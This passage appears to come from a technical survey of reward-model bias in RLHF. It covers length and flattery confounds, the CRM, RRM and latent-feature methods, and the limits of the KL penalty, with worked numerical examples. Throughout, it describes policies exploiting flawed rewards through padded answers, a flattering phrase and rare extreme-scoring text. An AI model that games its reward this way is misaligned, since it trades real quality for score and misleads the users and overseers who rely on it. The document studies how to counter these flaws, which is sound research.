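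Collecting comparisons on the policy's own text corrects overrated text much faster than underrated text. In the example with answers A, B and C, where nobody had judged C, the policy wrote C 56% of the time under one reward model and 6% under the other. If C is bad but overrated, about half of the next random pairs will compare it with A or B, but only 11% will if C is the best answer but underrated. With $10^{120}$ possible texts, an underrated kind of answer may never appear in a batch.

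### Assuming which features count

Length balancing and probes are based on the assumption that length should not affect the reward. In the quality-and-length example, assuming $w_l = 0$ is alone enough to make $(1, 0)$ the only fit, even if the labellers' true weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Causal methods use assumptions of this kind to restrict what a reward model can learn. CRM, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups texts by a suspected feature, such as length. It then adds a term to the training loss that penalises the reward model if what it computes is distributed differently across the groups. The aim is a reward that stays the same when only that feature changes.

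*Reward Bias Substitution* points out that equal distributions are necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose two short answers score 0 and 1, and padding them changes their scores to 1 and 0. The short and padded answers have the same score distribution, even though padding changed both scores. Like length balancing, forcing the distributions to match also penalises length if the longer answers really are better.

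On film and business reviews, CRM made policies less dependent on irrelevant concepts and better at judging sentiment. But one variant lowered accuracy on the film reviews by up to 21 points, possibly because a training run failed.

RRM, a method that adds artificial comparisons, produced a larger gain. It compares a response written for a prompt with one written for a different prompt and labels the first as the winner. A long or heavily formatted response then wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so features unrelated to the prompt do not predict the new labels. RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Gemma 2 9B policy on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% and made its answers shorter.

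RRM's artificial labels come from a rule rather than from people, so they add an assumption in the form of data. RRM's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that an answer to another prompt always loses. That rule doesn't determine which of two relevant answers is better. The reward model's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### Learning the hidden features

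Ng and colleagues try to separate real features from irrelevant ones before any reward training. Their first theorem requires a marker for the suspected bias, such as a record of each answer's length. It makes three assumptions:

1. Hidden variables generate the text, and each text corresponds to exactly one setting of them.
2. Some of these variables are statistically independent of the marker. The theorem treats these as free of the bias.
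3. The marker strongly affects the rest. Any event that depends on them has a different probability for at least two values of the marker.

Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and markers recovers the independent variables, up to a reversible change of coordinates. The proof is by contradiction and works with only two values of the marker. The recovered variables must have the same distribution for every value of the marker. But if they contained any information about the affected variables, then by the third assumption the probability of some event would change with the marker.

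Ng and colleagues train a network to compress each text into two sets of numbers and reconstruct the text from them, penalising it if the first set depends on the marker. The reward model then uses only the first set. They tested this on their data with the phrase "Yes, you are right." and on shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the tests varied this pattern. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

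| | Flattering phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| Reward model on the independent variables | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Removing the affected variables accounts for only a small part of the accuracy gain on shoe reviews. A reward model that kept them already reached 55%, so most of the rise from 31% came from the new representation. Removing them did reduce a measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15. The models were also small, built on BERT and GPT-2, and accuracy near 60% is too low for a usable reward.

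Ordinary text doesn't fit the assumptions well. The method treats the hidden variables as continuous, but texts are discrete, so the two can't correspond exactly. The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because confounds vary with quality. If longer answers contain more facts, completeness depends on length, and under the theorem completeness is among the variables to discard.

The test with the flattering phrase has the same problem. If users suggested correct and incorrect answers equally often, 80% of the training responses with the phrase were correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness was therefore not independent of the phrase. If the marker recorded the phrase, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method keeps the information about correctness, although the method did improve accuracy.

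The second theorem uses differences between labellers instead of a marker. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of hidden features and that the weights vary enough from person to person. This approach can't remove a bias that all labellers share, such as a liking for agreement. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a marker.

### Keeping the policy near familiar text

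The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards high scores, whether those scores are right or wrong, but it adds no information about the reward. Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better one 5% of the time and a padded one 5% of the time. The better answer is 1 higher than the ordinary one in both quality and length. The padded answer is 1 lower in quality and 3 higher in length, as before. Under the learned weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, both score 1 point more than the ordinary answer.

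| Weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Better answer | Padded answer | Average quality | Average quality with the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 23% | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

No value of $\beta$ makes the better answer more common than the padded one, because their learned rewards are equal. A strong penalty keeps padded answers rare, but it also prevents most of the improvement that a correct reward would bring.

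The penalty can still prevent a lot of harm. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation experiment, summaries scored much lower when the penalty was weak, and an ensemble prevented only part of the drop. But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that the best value of $\beta$ depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is. When feedback is unreliable, a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from exploiting the reward can also stop it from correcting mistakes it learned from demonstrations.

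The scale of the reward also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. A correction for bias often changes the scale by accident. If a reward is the sum of three independent features with equal variance, removing one reduces its standard deviation by 18%. Unless the developer rescales the corrected reward to the original standard deviation, the effect is the same as rescaling it and raising $\beta$ by 22%. The developer could then credit the correction with an improvement that came from a stronger penalty. This wouldn't show up in ranking accuracy, because rescaling leaves every ranking unchanged.

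The KL penalty protects least against rare text with extreme scores. Suppose a response has a starting probability of one in a million and scores 1,000 points above the rest. If the model learns to write it once in a thousand responses, the average reward rises by about 1 point, but the KL divergence rises by only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues found in 2024 that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem when reward errors have a heavy-tailed distribution. Capping the scores rules out such extreme cases, but a padded answer that scores just 1 point too high would stay below any reasonable cap.
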